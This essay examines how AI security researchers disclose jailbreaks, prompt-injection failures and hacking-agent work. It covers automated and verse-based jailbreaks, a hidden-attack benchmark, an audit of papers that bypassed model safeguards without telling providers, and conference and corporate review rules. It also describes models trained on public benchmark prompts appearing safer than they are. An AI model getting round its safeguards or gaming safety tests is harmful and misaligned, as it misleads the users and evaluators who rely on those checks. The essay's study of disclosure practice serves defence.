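In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a program that improves jailbreaks by trial and error. They mainly removed the harmful content rather than the method. They printed the patterns of four short attacks with the harmful request left blank, and one complete prompt with its answer cut short "for ethical reasons". They refer readers to a released artefact for full records of how the attacks developed.

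Withholding a model's answer is sensible, since instructions for causing harm can be more dangerous than the prompt that produced them. Leaving the request out of a published prompt does much less to prevent misuse, because an attacker already has a request to insert.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also show why other researchers want the records. They report success on every harmful request they tried against 36 models. But the program stopped searching as soon as an automated judge accepted an answer, and the same judge produced the final score, so any answer it wrongly accepted counted as a success. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 365 saved answers to two other judges, all three agreed on 80% of them. The original judge was usually the strictest, which is reassuring, but the answers came from only five of the 36 models. Other researchers would need the answers to extend this check.

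Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks written in verse, an attack that requires little more than knowing the idea. Their 20 poems succeeded about 62% of the time on average across 25 models. They withheld the poems and printed a harmless substitute about baking to show the structure. They told Wired they were being cautious because writing such a poem was probably easier than people might think. But if it is easy, withholding the poems stops only people who won't try writing their own.

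The missing poems matter more to anyone who wants to check the 62%, because a reader can't tell whether the poems were typical or unusually clever, or whether the judges marked the answers fairly. The team also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse, and these versions succeeded about 43% of the time. Other researchers can repeat that experiment with their own rewritten requests. A paper that withholds its best examples is much easier to trust if it also includes an experiment that outsiders can repeat.

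### Access for selected people

Researchers can also prepare two versions of their material. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways AI systems can turn untrusted text into harmful plans or code. The public version contains the test procedure, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. Where a model produced potentially harmful code, Schwarz replaced details such as file locations and system commands with blanks but kept the order of the steps. Readers can therefore follow how the failure happened without getting a working program.

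The restricted version contains complete transcripts. Schwarz shares them with reviewers who agree to keep them confidential and with the affected companies, so that the companies can fix the problem and test the fix. He also contacted the companies about each failure he observed. Without the transcripts, the public still learns what kind of failure to look for.

He can also give reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files. Like the hashes that Anthropic publishes for its findings, it would reveal any later change to the files, so an auditor could confirm that two reviewers had received the same evidence. The commitment can't show that the evidence was sound, because files from a badly designed experiment can be hashed too.

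People who haven't seen the files have to trust those who have. Schwarz says that access outside the two groups isn't automatically granted or advertised. The rule is clear, but it leaves out researchers who want to build a defence and work for neither an affected company nor a conference.

Access on request has a similar problem. An author who receives an email from a stranger can judge the sender by little except their employer, publications and mutual acquaintances. Someone at a famous university will probably get the files more easily than a self-taught researcher or a security engineer at a small firm. Both Owiredu-Ashley and Schwarz describe themselves as independent researchers, so they might have to prove they can be trusted under somebody else's scheme. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't explain how he verifies people.

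Access by request also depends on one person continuing to answer. If the author changes jobs or loses the files, nobody can check the result, even if the danger has passed. Authors could avoid some of these problems by leaving the material with a university or conference, stating who qualifies for access, and setting a date to review the restriction.

### A benchmark with hidden attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, used more elaborate controls for a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first sent directly and then disguised with known jailbreak methods. Across all models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were disguised.

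They divided the material as follows.

| Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much less safe it became under attack | Each model's results for particular kinds of harm or attack |
| Average results across all models for each kind of harm and attack | The specific attacks and the disguised requests |
| The rules for judging answers, and the judges' error rates | The judges' prompts, settings and component models |
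| The system for classifying attacks | The code that carries out the attacks |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attacks, one of which is that releasing them would make misuse easier. This reason is weaker than it would be for new attacks, because the benchmark uses methods from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and a skilled attacker can already find many of them. Still, a tested collection with code would save attackers time.

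The better reason for withholding prompts is that developers can train a model on a published test. Suppose a model resists 60% of a benchmark's attacks and 60% of similar unseen attacks, and that training on the published prompts raises these figures to 95% and 62%. Anyone relying on the benchmark would think failures had fallen from 40% to 5%, when failures against new attacks had fallen only to 38%. The problem applies to any test whose questions are public. It can arise without deliberate cheating, because a model may pick up the prompts from the web during ordinary training.

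For its general safety benchmark, MLCommons divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private set for official results. This lets researchers see what the test is like without letting developers prepare for the exact questions. Other groups control access to their prompts or generate new ones regularly.

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a lack of information was what held attackers back. For weapons that could kill many people, they don't expect to ever publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. An attacker could use a list of the models most likely to help with such weapons to choose which one to use.

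They reached a different decision about child sexual exploitation, even though it is the only category whose content has no lawful use. They expect to publish results for individual models later, because child-safety experts told them these would help organisations that respond to this abuse. For now, they are withholding detailed results for individual models in every category, mainly to avoid misleading readers while they can't give reliable margins of error, rather than to keep information from attackers.

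Outside reviewers may apply to see the evidence, but so far Maple and colleagues mention only one completed review of the attack code. A member organisation of the consortium carried it out, which makes it less independent than a review by an outsider. Staff from companies that make AI models or the chips that run them, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, also helped write the benchmark.

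Independent checks would be especially useful here because some of the results are odd. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when they received the same requests directly. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. These explanations have very different implications for someone choosing a model, but readers can't tell which is right from the public averages alone.

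### What papers on hacking agents report

The compromises so far come from researchers who thought about what to release. To see how often researchers in one field do this, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. Security teams use such agents to test their own networks, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack someone else's.

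| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of the 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 49 | 91% |
| Awareness of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the code | 21 | 39% |
| Offensive prompts in the paper, without the full code | 6 | 11% |
| At least one concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| Telling the model's provider about the bypass | 0 | 0% |

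Half the papers gave readers either code or offensive prompts. Nearly all described precautions such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These precautions stop an experiment from accidentally damaging other people's computers, but they don't protect anyone after publication, because an attacker who downloads the agent can run it without them.

Happe and Cito counted three kinds of concrete measure: reporting a flaw or bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. Only four papers contained such advice. Another 13 offered general recommendations, such as hardening a system. If these count as well, the number of papers with some measure against misuse rises from eight to 17, still only about a third of the total.

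General advice may be more useful than the strict count suggests. Only one paper reported new vulnerabilities, so the agents mostly used familiar attacks, and familiar defences should stop many of them. But an agent can make these attacks faster and cheaper, which gives defenders less time to respond.

Of the papers whose authors released code or prompts, 70% discussed dual use, compared with 44% of the others. Seeing the danger evidently didn't stop people from publishing. Releasing a tool may have made some authors feel that they had to discuss its risks.

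In four of the other 27 papers, the authors said they had withheld code or restricted access for security reasons. The remaining 23 had no statement about whether the code was available. Some of those authors may have worried about misuse, while others may have had untidy code or wanted to sell it, so a missing statement isn't necessarily a sign of caution. Defenders also can't infer from it whether attackers can get the tool.

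The most striking result is the absence of jailbreak reports to model providers, but there is an innocent explanation. The nine papers describe getting past a model's refusals as a step towards building the agent, not as a discovery. Many AI companies also exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, so the researchers may have assumed that providers did not want reports of known ones. In three papers, researchers did tell a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. A known jailbreak that still works can also be worth reporting, because the provider may believe it has been blocked.

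Happe and Cito could assess only what the papers reported. A researcher who emailed a provider about a bypass but didn't mention the email in the paper would count as not having told the provider. Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They then had two language models repeat the coding and reviewed every disagreement. They also build hacking agents, and one of the two papers from which they traced later work was their own. That makes them less likely to be hostile to the field, and their criticism also applies to them.

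### What the conferences require

Most of these papers report work done before the main security conferences introduced their 2026 ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the rules of six conferences, and the table shows the four leading conferences. "Conditional" means a conference requires something only in certain circumstances, or merely encourages it.

| | USENIX Security | IEEE Symposium | ACM CCS | NDSS |
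|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of dual use | Conditional | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
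| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify the people their work could affect, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the risks or list the risks that remain. ACM CCS refers authors to these rules when its own ethics requirement applies. NDSS expects authors to address the possible consequences of both doing and publishing their research. The two smaller conferences in the comparison, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, have only a sentence or two on the subject.

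All six conferences can reject a paper for breaking the rules. Only 20 of the 54 papers in the audit had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium now require, and only four explicitly weighed the harms and stated a decision. Many authors would therefore have to write more, but it is less certain that they would do anything else differently.

A team that tests a hacking agent on its own isolated computers, using known attacks, has no human subjects, so it probably doesn't need approval from an ethics board. It has found no new flaw, so it has nothing to report to a vendor. The team can write a careful section about its agent's dangers, list the risks it hasn't reduced, and release the code. Happe and Cito expect many authors to comply with conference rules this way. They want conferences to ask directly about code release, reports of bypassed safeguards and advice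 for defenders.

Other rules push authors to release more. USENIX Security introduced an open-science policy for 2025 that requires authors to share their artefacts by default and justify any exceptions. Conferences also award badges to papers whose artefacts reviewers have obtained and tested. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench, a widely used jailbreak test, requires anyone who submits an attack to release the artefacts.

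Conferences have good reasons to ask for code. Tramèr and colleagues relied on having it when they broke 13 published defences. But researchers who publish an attack may now be told both to reduce misuse and to share the tool. An exception for dangerous material can resolve this conflict, provided that reviewers don't treat a missing artefact as a sign of weak research. A conference could help by letting its artefact reviewers test restricted code confidentially and award the same badge, so that readers know someone outside the team has run it.

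Conference rules also come too late for papers already posted as preprints, because a rejection doesn't remove them from the web. In the audit, 19 of the 54 papers came from a search for preprints that the main database of published work had missed. These preprints were at least as careful as the other papers on most points, and a larger share of them discussed ethics. But 68% came with code or prompts, compared with 40% of the other papers. With so few papers, both differences could be due to chance.

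### Review before publication

To prevent a harmful release, reviewers would have to see a paper before the preprint appears. Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed this in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggesting that researchers in especially risky areas assess the danger before deciding how much to publish. They also discussed sharing some results only within trusted groups, and keeping a powerful system on a central server where its owner could control who used it.

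In 2019, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started a public argument about the proposal. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A clear majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harm before publication. Supporting review in general is easier than letting a committee delay your own paper, and the survey took place before anyone had much experience of such committees.

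The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on the subject in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work and research leaders to consider them early in a project, when changing direction is still easy. It also asked conferences to set up a separate process for papers that raised serious concerns. By then NeurIPS had begun asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. The security conferences' rules extend this practice, but authors still make most of the decisions about their preprints.

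Early review could catch problems that authors miss. An outside reviewer might have asked Owiredu-Ashley why he was withholding prompts but releasing a model that writes them. MLCommons, for example, sent its preliminary results and disclosure plan to members of its working group and outside experts before publication, and the advice it received on child sexual exploitation changed what it plans to release. MLCommons has also contributed to work on an international standard that covers responsible disclosure.

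A consortium with dozens of experts can organise a review more easily than a student with a new jailbreak. An independent researcher has no institution to provide one, and a central committee would need to answer within days to keep people from bypassing it. The committee would also accumulate unpublished attacks, making it a target for theft, like the clearing house proposed for jailbreak reports. A sensible first step would be to limit review to code, prompts and tools that substantially reduce the work of an attack. Researchers could then publish general descriptions of attacks without waiting for review.

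### When the reviewer is the employer

AI companies already review their employees' papers before publication and can block them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers said it had become harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad.

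In one case, according to the newspaper, Google DeepMind blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared that publication would look like a hostile act towards OpenAI. A person close to Google DeepMind said that the company didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

Google DeepMind researchers helped publish papers on extracting ChatGPT's training data, stealing part of a production model, and successfully attacking Google's own filter, Model Armor. These examples show that some security research gets through the company's review, but not how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar papers it stopped.

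Companies have also interfered with the content of papers. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told some authors to strike a positive tone. Those cases concerned the social effects of AI rather than attacks on it, but managers could soften the description of a security flaw in the same way.

Companies have legitimate reasons to delay a paper. A team that discovers a flaw in its employer's model should give the engineers time to fix it, just as it would for another company. But the motive for a delay may be commercial, as it may be when a vendor asks an outside researcher to stay quiet. That motive is harder to judge when everyone who has seen the paper works for the company.

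The length and scope of a restriction can help show whether it is for security or commercial reasons. A delay for security should end when the company has fixed the flaw, or after a set period if it can't. It should also allow a general warning in the meantime if users can protect themselves. A commercial restriction is more likely to have no end date and to cover the existence of the flaw as well as the prompt. It may also apply differently to a rival's weaknesses than to the company's own.

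Without releasing any attacks, a company that wanted outsiders to believe its explanation could publish yearly figures on how many security papers it had delayed, for how long and why. It could also let authors appeal to someone outside the product team.
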